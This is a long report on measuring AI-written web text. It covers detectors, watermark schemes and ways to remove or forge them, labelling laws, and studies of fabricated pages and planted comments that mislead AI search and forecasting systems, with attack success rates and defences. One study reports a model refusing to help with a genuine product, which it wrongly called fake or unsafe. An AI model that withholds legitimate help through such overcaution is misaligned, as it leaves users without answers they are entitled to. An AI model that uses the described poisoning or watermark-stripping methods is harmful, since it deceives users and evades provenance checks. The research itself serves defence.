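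Pew's results also show why a single false-positive rate can be misleading. The model flagged 0.8% of .gov pages in early 2026, which is below its overall false-positive rate of about 1%, so the formula would give a negative share. But the model flagged only about 0.3% of .gov pages from before ChatGPT, and with that rate the estimate is positive. The estimate is still very uncertain, because the model flagged only about five of the 669 .gov pages in the sample.

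To check its results, Pew ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3. The two detectors flagged similar shares of pages overall, but this is weak confirmation because Pew had chosen its threshold to make their results similar. They agreed on 96% of individual pages, but high agreement is expected when most pages are easy to recognise as human. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each did not flag more than a third of the pages that the other flagged. Pew therefore warns against treating the result for any one page as definitive.

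Visokay and colleagues built the correction into a larger statistical model, with separate error rates for different languages and types of page. Their estimate of 24% for the whole crawlable web still depends on some difficult choices. For example, they excluded one set of test texts on which the open Pangram model did very well, but which resembled texts it had been trained on. Including that set would have raised the assumed share of AI text that the model catches from 72.5% to 90% and lowered the estimate by about a fifth.

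A harder problem is telling whether more flags mean more machine text or more false positives. People may be picking up the style of chatbots, for instance. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the false-positive rate changed only once, after 2021. In a small pilot, they let it change gradually instead, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. The data could not show which assumption was better. The sharp rise in the share of machine text is much more certain than the share's exact level.

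### Disguised and AI-assisted text

Disguised text makes all these figures too low, because the researchers tested their detectors mainly on undisguised text. If a fifth of machine-written articles had gone through a humanizer good enough that detectors caught only 4% of them, Graphite's detectors would catch about 80% of machine text overall instead of 99%, and the corrected estimate would rise from 49.6% to 62%. Nobody knows what fraction is actually disguised. Most companies that publish cheap articles may see no reason to disguise them, especially if search engines don't penalise a page only for being machine-written.

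The main problem with AI-assisted text is deciding what to count. Dolezal and colleagues include AI-assisted pages in the 35%, and Pew's threshold is low enough to include pages that a model only edited. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-generated or AI-assisted, but it did not test its detectors on articles that a model drafted and a person then rewrote. If such articles are common, their wording may be mixed enough for one detector to classify them as human and another as AI.

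Visokay and colleagues compared detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with a model. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%, although they had detected almost equal shares of fully machine-written English text. Estimates of how much web text is AI-written therefore depend partly on how the detector classifies texts with shared authorship. The effect seems small in Graphite's sample, since GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of articles "Mixed" and Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%. The figures could also be low because the detectors rarely identify mixed authorship.

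### Tone, variety and false statements

Some changes in the web's writing are visible without a detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent. Words that models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also more than doubled in frequency, but most of that increase had happened by the second half of 2023. These counts avoid a detector's errors, but they can't separate machine-written pages from pages by people who have adopted the same habits.

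Dolezal and colleagues tested whether machine text is changing the web in other ways. They calculated what share of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted in each of 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, and compared that share with several measures of the writing.

Tone showed the clearest change. In months with more AI text, a sentiment classifier rated a larger share of pages as positive (a correlation of 0.56). The average positive score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. The classifier was trained on tweets and processed only the first 500 characters of each page, so an advertisement with a cheerful opening would score highly regardless of the rest of its text.

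Pages also became more alike in meaning. The researchers measured this with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Average similarity between pages rose with the share of AI text (a correlation of 0.47). Pairs of AI pages had an average similarity of 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both averages are low on a scale where identical texts score 1, as expected for random pages on unrelated subjects.

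These monthly correlations can't show that AI text caused the changes, because the share of AI text rose throughout the period and anything else that rose would also correlate with them. Comparisons between AI pages and other pages are better evidence, but the two groups may differ in subject as well as origin. If companies use models mostly to promote products, those pages would be cheerful and alike even if people had written them.

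Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed on the question believed that individual styles were disappearing. They measured style by how many three-letter sequences two pages had in common. This measure would probably miss much of what readers mean by a generic voice, such as every article ending with the same kind of moral.

They also found no significant link between AI text and false statements. A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people searched for evidence on them. The share they refuted was slightly lower in months with more AI text, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27).

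This is weak evidence that machine text is as accurate as human text. Each checker handled five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. Samples that small could miss a substantial change. The error rate also included only claims that the checkers could refute. If a page contained an invented customer story or minor local event, a checker would probably find no evidence either way and mark it "Not Enough Evidence", which did not count as an error.

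## Watermarks and records of origin

Style-based detectors depend on differences that happen to exist between human and machine prose. A watermark is a statistical pattern deliberately added to text while a model generates it. Other methods record where the text came from or how somebody wrote it, without changing the wording.

### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, propose a watermark that works in four steps for every token:

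1. The model scores all the tokens that could come next, as usual.
2. A program converts the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens.
4. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, then draws the next token.

Raising a token's score by 2 multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose that after "The train to Leeds was", the token "late" is red and "cancelled" and "empty" are green. The probability of "late" falls from 0.6 to 0.17, while "cancelled" rises from 0.3 to 0.62 and "empty" from 0.1 to 0.21. The boost has little effect when one token is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% after "Barack" and is red, its probability falls only to 99.3%.

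Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can rebuild them from the text alone, without running the model. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about γ. If g of the T tokens in a text are green, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is how many standard deviations the green count is above the expected count. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07. A text with 140 green tokens has a z of 40/7.07, or about 5.7. An unmarked text has roughly a one in 130 million chance of scoring that high.

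Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when its z-score is above 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens in a 200-token text. The false-positive rate is then about 3 in 100,000. This rate is calculated, so it doesn't depend on which human writers were tested. It should apply to second-language students as well as novelists, because neither group has more reason to choose green words.

Repetition can make this calculation wrong. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article about Barack Obama gains a green token every time it uses the full name. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once. Even without repetition, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 300 false flags in ten million human texts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised this problem in 2024 when it explained why it had not released a text watermark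 it had built.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 texts, each 200 tokens long, that a small open model had written. The texts averaged 160 green tokens each, and the test detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed were predictable, typically passages that the model had memorised from its training data. The test detected all of the texts in the three quarters with the least predictable wording.

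### SynthID-Text

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, has a setting that leaves those probabilities unchanged on average.

It chooses each token by a tournament. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. A secret key and the preceding tokens (usually four) determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate. A 1 beats a 0, and the program settles ties at random. The full method starts with more candidates and plays several rounds, with new values in each. A detector with the key recalculates the values and averages them. The average should be 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

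Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the strength of the signal after one round:

chance that the chosen token has a value of 1 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

C is the chance that both candidates are the same token, in which case the tournament can't affect the choice. For the train to Leeds, C = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, which gives a chance of 0.635. If the model is 99% sure of the next token, the chance is only about 0.505, so the token provides almost no evidence.

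The key makes "late" more likely in some contexts and "cancelled" more likely in others, and these effects average out. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check where they came from.

In a live trial, Google sent part of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the trial itself, published only aggregate results and used the setting designed to preserve the model's probabilities. The trial is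 good evidence that users didn't mind the watermark, but it didn't measure how often a detector would find it.

Nemecek and colleagues measured detection using the public version of SynthID-Text and two open models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, their detector caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. These rates are far below the 98.4% for green lists, even though the threshold was much less strict. The studies used different models, so the watermark may not account for the whole gap. Google also distributes a trained detector that might do better than the simple average Nemecek and colleagues used.

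Detection of the watermark was barely better than chance on computer code, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had few choices to make. Many users had complained that watermarking would damage code. With the watermark, the share of programs that worked fell by three percentage points on one model and didn't measurably change on the other.

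### Removing, forging and omitting the mark

Replacing a token in a watermarked text also changes the values of later tokens that depend on it. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces a random share e of the tokens, and each value depends on the h tokens before it, a share (1 − e)^(h+1) of the values stays intact. Because the detector can't identify the intact values, the length of text it needs for the same evidence grows with the inverse square of that share. With h = 4, replacing 10% of tokens leaves 59% of the values intact and requires about 2.9 times as much text, while replacing 20% leaves 33% intact and requires 9.3 times as much.

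Light edits can remove a watermark from a short document but leave it intact in a long one. Nemecek and colleagues report that paraphrasing by a second model greatly weakens the watermark and that translation removes it.

A 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues shows that an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse, provided the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer and can make random changes that eventually lead to many other good answers. The attacker keeps only the changes that preserve quality. After enough of them, the text is close to a random choice from the good answers to the prompt. A detector with a low false-positive rate can't flag most good answers, so it will probably miss this one.

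The argument resembles Ponde and colleagues' theorem about rewriting, but it requires less, because the text only has to lose its mark, not match human writing. It rules out a universal guarantee against attackers with these abilities, but Delbianco and colleagues stress that it doesn't make every real watermark useless. Other researchers have proved guarantees against particular kinds of editing. The attack also takes effort, so someone forging one important document may be more likely to attempt it than someone publishing thousands of low-value pages.

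Marks can also end up on text that a model didn't originate. If a journalist asks Claude to translate an article, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose the words, although the reporting is the journalist's. An attacker who had worked out a company's green lists could also forge its mark by writing a defamatory statement in green words, so that it appeared to come from the company's model. Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but it also prevents outsiders from running the test. Nemecek and colleagues mention public-key schemes, which let anyone check a mark but not forge one.

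Models with downloadable weights leave a larger gap. The program that samples the tokens adds the watermark, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can use a program that doesn't. Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that researchers have trained models to reproduce the pattern without a special sampling program. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which may weaken the pattern.

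Anthropic says that its watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Failing to find the watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would have a different key.

The watermark identifies the model but not the user, unless the company gives each customer a separate key. Anthropic says its watermark contains no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test could confirm or refute this, and that checking it would require an audit of how the company manages its keys.

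### Records kept outside the wording

A provider could instead store everything its model writes and search it when someone submits a text to be checked. This can work even for text too predictable to carry much of a watermark. If the search compares meanings as well as exact words, it may also find paraphrases. A close match to a long text is strong evidence that the provider's system produced it, and the account records may show who requested it.

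The provider would need to keep the prompts too. If a student pasted in her own essay and asked the model to correct the commas, her essay would be stored as the model's output. Storing everyone's conversations also seriously reduces their privacy, and one company's records can't be used to identify text from another's model. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, a draft of the EU's code of practice allowed providers to use logging or "fingerprinting" where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable.

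Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued the note and whether anyone has since altered the file. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo editors also use. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Claude attaches such notes to supported files, and that converting, re-saving or taking a screenshot of a file can remove them. Plain text loses the note even more easily, because copying a paragraph from a chat window into an email copies only the characters. Schnell adds that a valid signature doesn't establish that the file's recorded history is true or complete.

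A log of the writing process, such as a draft history with three hours of false starts and reordered paragraphs, supports a student's claim to have composed an essay. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the student could have typed out a chatbot's answer from another screen and added some revisions. Supervising the writing mostly prevents this. A missing log shows little, because many people write in programs that don't keep one.

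An instructor can also question the student in person. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose a particular example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument still holds under a new assumption. The answers show what the student understands now, which may be what the instructor wanted to know. They don't prove who wrote the essay, because a student could study a chatbot's essay well enough to defend it, and a nervous student might struggle to defend her own.

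### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied. Publishers have a separate duty to label some AI-generated text for readers.

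The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The final code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns this duty into specific commitments. Companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and its list of providers includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

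Delbianco and colleagues explain that the code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark, but makes an exception for free-form text because such text can't reliably keep metadata. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. A text just above that length may carry a compliant watermark but still be too short to test reliably. The code acknowledges this problem and lets companies restrict access to their text detectors, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use them.

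It is less clear whether the duty covers computer code. The law firm William Fry interprets the Commission's guidelines as excluding source code and including separate explanations of it, but Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered.

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on text from services such as chatbots and writing assistants, and hidden information about the content's origin in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Text copied out of a labelled file can therefore lose both the label and the metadata.

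California's AI Transparency Act covers generated images, video and audio, but not text. It requires large providers to put hidden origin information in this content and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

### Compliance for text

Signing the code commits a company to marking its text, but doesn't show that it has done so. By early December 2026, Anthropic's support table listed text watermarks for every Claude model it covered, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Six older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, so most people who receive a suspicious text can't check it for the mark.

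Desyatirikov tried to test Claude's watermark without the detector. He asked the models to copy a forty-digit number into a sentence and complete the sentence with one of four fruits. He varied only the number's last digit. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing that digit should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction however the sentence begins.

In September, the last digit changed the share of answers naming the most common fruit by up to 57 percentage points on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked. The change was up to 12 points on Sonnet 5 and 7 on Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic didn't yet list as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. In a similar test, an open model without a watermark showed a shift as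 large as Fable's.

The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to its list of watermarked models. With the same prompts and no refusals, Sonnet 5's figure rose from 12 to 47 points, and its digit biases closely matched Fable's. A natural bias toward certain digits would not explain why the pattern appeared only after the listing. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift, even though Desyatirikov had used the default settings. He could not explain this result.

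## Fabricated pages that mislead AI search systems

Detectors and watermarks can help establish who or what wrote a page, but an AI search system also depends on whether the pages it retrieves are true. If it retrieves a fabricated source, a page that presents invented facts as a genuine report, review or study, it may repeat those facts to the user.

### False evidence without instructions

Suppose someone asks an AI search system for a good antivirus program, and one of the pages it retrieves is a review of a program that doesn't exist. The review describes laboratory tests that nobody carried out. It contains no instructions for the model. The model reaches the conclusion that would be reasonable if the tests were real.

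Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a page contains instructions to the model, such as an order to recommend the program. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages, because a search system doesn't need to follow them. But the system does need the pages' factual claims to write an answer, so developers can't train the model to ignore those too.

Search-ranking tricks work at an earlier stage, by making a page more likely to appear among the results. They can promote a fabricated review as well as a restaurant's accurate menu. Marketers call the version aimed at AI answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

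Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared hidden instructions with hidden false evidence. They put both in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display but a program may read. The instructions led Gemini 3 Flash to recommend the attacker's product in 2.3% of cases, and the false evidence did so in 18.2%. Across the 13 models tested, the averages were 0.3% and 2.4%, respectively. Fabricated pages with nothing hidden worked much better than either.

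### Fabricated recommendations

Chen and colleagues' test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers chose a product or service for the fabricated pages to promote. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages, using real search results as a guide, and human reviewers removed features that might have shown the pages were fabricated. A program then replaced the top result, or the top three, in a list of ten Google results with these pages.

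Each model answered every question once with the original results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, making 308 cases per model. The success rate is the share of the 264 manipulated cases in which the answer recommended the promoted product. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | All six kinds | One fake institution | Three separate fake sources | Three fake sources citing one another |
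|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14% | 25% | 37% |

The overall rates include three kinds of manipulation that rarely worked, so they understate the risk from the others. Smaller models tended to recommend the promoted product more often than larger ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, and DeepSeek's smaller model did so more than twice as often as its larger one. Chen and colleagues warn that people who use cheaper models may get less protection without knowing it.

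When the fake sources cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still moved noticeably toward it. Asking the model to check its own work may not help much. On consumer-technology questions, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate judge that wasn't told about the attack gave them 0.30. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 checked some of its other verdicts and agreed with all of them.

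These rates apply only when the fabricated pages are already in the search results. If an attacker's pages appeared in 10% of relevant searches and the model accepted them in 30% of those searches, the attack would affect 3% of answers.

### Separate sources and copies

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product much more often when fabricated sources of apparently different kinds agreed. It did so 39% of the time with one fabricated source, 55% with two of different kinds, such as an institution and a news site, and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source two or three times had almost no effect, and the position of the pages among the ten results made no measurable difference.

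A model that discounts copies but gives full weight to separate sources is behaving sensibly if those sources are independent. Suppose reviewers are four times as likely to praise a good product as a bad one. One favourable review then multiplies the odds that the product is good by 4, and three independent ones multiply them by 64, but three copies of one review still multiply them only by 4. If one person invented three separate reviews, they are no better evidence than one invented review.

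Fabricated sources that cited one another worked at least as well as separate ones on every model outside the Gemini family, even though they should count for less because they openly depend on the same original claim. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an apparent authority, as well as agreement among sources, before they recommend an unfamiliar product.

### Rejecting real products

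Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the fabricated recommendations by flagging some results as possibly coordinated and answering from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have relied more on its training, since it searched less often.

Claude's suspicion also made it less useful when sources were genuine. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant that can act on a user's behalf. With genuine search results, Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten appropriately. When the researchers added three fabricated sources for an add-on that didn't exist, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini always gave the user the command to install it.

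A new product with little coverage can look like an invented one, and installing the wrong add-on could do real damage. The size of the risk seems to affect Claude's answers. When four of the questions involved only reading information, such as checking flight prices instead of booking, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, although it still usually gave no useful answer. The problem may also be narrow, since Claude made no false rejections in three questions about a competing assistant or eight about ordinary developer tools.

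### False news in forecasts

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that search recent news to forecast things like share prices and election results. Their attacker knows the question but not which system will answer it, and can only publish articles. For each of 183 questions about shares and 308 about sports, politics and economic data, a language model wrote a news report of an invented event that favoured one outcome. The reports about shares contained no prices or forecasts, so the forecasting model had to work out what the event implied.

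In the main test, the researchers placed the fabricated article first among the five passages that the model read. They then counted how many of the forecasts that had opposed the article's position switched to it. The switch rate was 82% on share questions and 74% on the others. Some of this is chance, since 17% of the opposing share forecasts switched when the researchers reran them without the article. The rate varied by subject, from 51% for sports to 88% for politics.

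Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position to test whether any extra article would have the same effect. The genuine article changed the decision on 22% of share forecasts and 17% of the other questions, compared with 64% and 52% for the fabricated one. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the fabricated article claims. But the control doesn't show that models believe false news more readily than true news, because the attacker's articles were written to bear on the exact question. A genuine report of an equally important event might justifiably have changed as many forecasts.

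The attack barely affects average accuracy. The share forecasts were right about the direction 48% of the time without the fabricated article and 52% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The attacker has to guess the outcome in advance and is right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancel out. Someone who monitored only the average would miss the attack, even though users would mostly be following the attacker's guesses.

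Zhang and Stadie also tried two fabricated articles that supported opposite outcomes, expecting the model to become less certain. Instead, the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% without either article to 31% with both. Of the model's written explanations, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none expressed doubt about the forecast's direction.

### Getting into the results

A fabricated article can't mislead a system that doesn't retrieve it. When Zhang and Stadie added the fabricated articles to an archive of genuine news and let the systems search it, four simple systems retrieved them in only 2% to 4% of runs. A fifth, which matched both keywords and meaning, retrieved them in 15%.

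More elaborate systems were much more likely to retrieve the fabricated article. The researchers rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These run eight or ten searches for evidence in parallel, each with several queries, and combine the forecasts. On 60 questions about shares, they retrieved the article in 88% and 90% of runs, compared with 17% for the best of the simple systems. They also read more genuine news in each run, which weakened the article's effect. With the same models, one of the elaborate systems switched 54% of the forecasts that had opposed the article after reading it, compared with 80% for the simple systems. On political questions, where the elaborate systems searched for themselves, they still switched 63% and 74%.

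The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages. On the open web, a fabricated article would compete with far more material, so an exposure rate of 90% may be too high for systems in use.

An attacker may be able to mislead an AI search system by adding a comment to an existing page instead of creating a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They found that three open systems kept retrieving the same forum threads and other user-written pages for related questions. Anyone can comment on many of these pages. The researchers simulated such comments, without posting anything, by adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search summary of one page per topic. The systems retrieved the altered page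 in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented name.

Here too, the results depended on the subject. After retrieving the altered page, one system mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service every time, but no system mentioned an invented cryptocurrency investment more than 30% of the time. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models might do better. The researchers didn't attack commercial systems because that would have meant publishing false content, but they did count those systems' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations for Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent.

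This kind of manipulation already happens. After an early draft of the study circulated, a medical supplements forum recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted test articles on nine public sites that AI search platforms often cite. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a familiar subject. Eight of ten platforms cited the articles about the invented concept within a week.

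A citation doesn't mean that the article influenced the answer, so the researchers had put distinctive phrases and numbers in each article. These figures count only answers from platforms that had cited an article on the subject, starting on the day they first did so:

| Subject | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating its distinctive details |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 63% | 32% |
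| Invented product | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 19% | 4% |

Across all platforms and subjects over the week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated its details. The invented concept probably did best because no other pages discussed it, so the platforms had little else to retrieve.

Where the researchers published also mattered. In a separate test, articles on sites that a platform often cited appeared in its answers sooner than matching articles elsewhere, and 40 posts on the researchers' own blog produced no citations within a week. The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts, and one AI search platform cited one of them within an hour. The method is cheap, but a single purchase isn't enough to tell how often such services succeed.

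### Defences at the time of retrieval

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues told three models to examine sources, compare them and look for hidden instructions. The attacks' success rate fell from 31% to 25% against Gemini 3 Flash and from 17% to 6% against MiniMax-M2.7. Other changes to a system can make it more vulnerable. When they ran Gemini 3 Flash with OpenClaw's usual settings, the success rate of attacks involving a single fake institution rose from 27% to 59%.

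Zhang and Stadie tested two stronger defences. In one, passage filtering, the model examines each passage on its own before forecasting and discards any it judges fabricated. This removed almost every fabricated article, and the share of opposing forecasts that switched fell from 74% to 23%. But it also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of genuine articles that reported fresh news. A model can't use its training to check events that happened after it was trained, so real news can look as doubtful as invented news.

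Partitioned retrieval divides the archive into parts, makes a forecast from each and reports the median. If seven of eight parts give forecasts of about −1% for a share price, and a fabricated article in the eighth produces a forecast of +3%, the median is still about −1%. In the test most favourable to this defence, it reduced the rate from 82% to 14%.

Both defences changed forecasts even without an attack. Filtering changed 27% of decisions and partitioning changed 21%, although rerunning the undefended systems also changed 18% and 9%, respectively. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, but filtering left the system with fewer forecasts strong enough to act on.

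An attacker who knows about a defence can also adapt to it. Articles that report the same invented event from different angles can reach several parts of a partitioned archive. With four such articles, 38% of forecasts switched, up from 15%. Genuine articles with one altered fact often got past the filter, though they were less effective than completely invented ones. Together, the two defences kept the share that switched to 11% or less against four articles of either kind. With 16 altered articles, that share rose to 18%, compared with 9% by chance.

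The combination discarded 39% of genuine passages and required 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. It also works only for someone who controls the archive. A system that searches the open web can't divide the web into parts this way, so the filter is the only one of these two defences it can use.

Blocking user-written sites would stop the attack that Zhang and colleagues studied. When they blocked these sites for one system, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand accounts, such as a customer's description of how to cancel a contract. Blocking a fixed list of sites would also miss fabricated pages on other sites.

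Detectors of machine text offer little help. Zhang and colleagues tested Binoculars on forum snippets with and without the added text, and it had an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Even a better detector would not show whether a page was true. A filter for garbled text would tend to discard ordinary posts instead of the altered snippets, because the altered snippets were more fluent.

Checking whether sources are independent might work better. In 29% of attacked runs, the final stage of one forecasting system flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage, but the system had no rule for giving such events less weight. Zhang and Stadie suggest adding one. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing claims to their origins and checking whether sources that agree are independent. Neither team tested these ideas. They could also lead a system to ignore real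 news that only one outlet has reported so far.

### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that propagandists already mislead chatbots in this way concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They concluded that it was deliberately targeting AI systems. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

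Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions four times in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

The questions explain little of the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, and five more were equally narrow. Even if all 21 false answers came from these ten questions, the false-answer rate for them would be under 7%. The choice of chatbots may matter more, since NewsGuard tested at least six that Alyukov and colleagues didn't. The two teams may also have classified answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its rules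 for classifying answers, and that it counted claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last objection is less convincing because The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked answers separately.

The 5% figure is uncertain too, because it comes from 13 questions asked 32 times each on a single day. A different 13 questions might have given a quite different result.

The studies also disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. NewsGuard attributes it to "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false claims so that AI systems will pick them up through training or search. Alyukov and colleagues point to data voids, subjects on which so little reliable text exists that a search returns whatever is available. Ordinary low-quality AI pages can also fill a data void, even without an attacker.

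Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming worked, answers would cite Pravda on all kinds of questions, but if data voids were the cause, they would cite it only on obscure ones. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were to narrow questions, and none were to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

This is good evidence that scarce coverage helps Pravda pages reach chatbots, but weaker evidence that the network deliberately targets such gaps. Someone trying to influence chatbots would have reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media cover the same subject. That suggests the network isn't aiming specifically at data voids, though bulk publishing could still fill some of them.

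The 2025 study did not run two tests that would help separate the explanations. If chatbots stopped citing Pravda after reliable pages about a false claim appeared, the lack of reliable pages was probably the cause. If a chatbot repeated the claim with its search function turned off, it had probably learned the claim in training.

Pravda's material can also reach AI systems through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. Many of these pages are biographies or chronologies, so a link doesn't necessarily mean the page repeats a false claim.

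It isn't clear how much of the network's text is machine-written rather than translated or copied. There is better evidence of machine writing in a different campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites and found that 50 of them had at least one article containing leftover instructions or comments from a language model. These traces show how the articles were produced, but they don't show whether the articles misled chatbots.

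### Later audits

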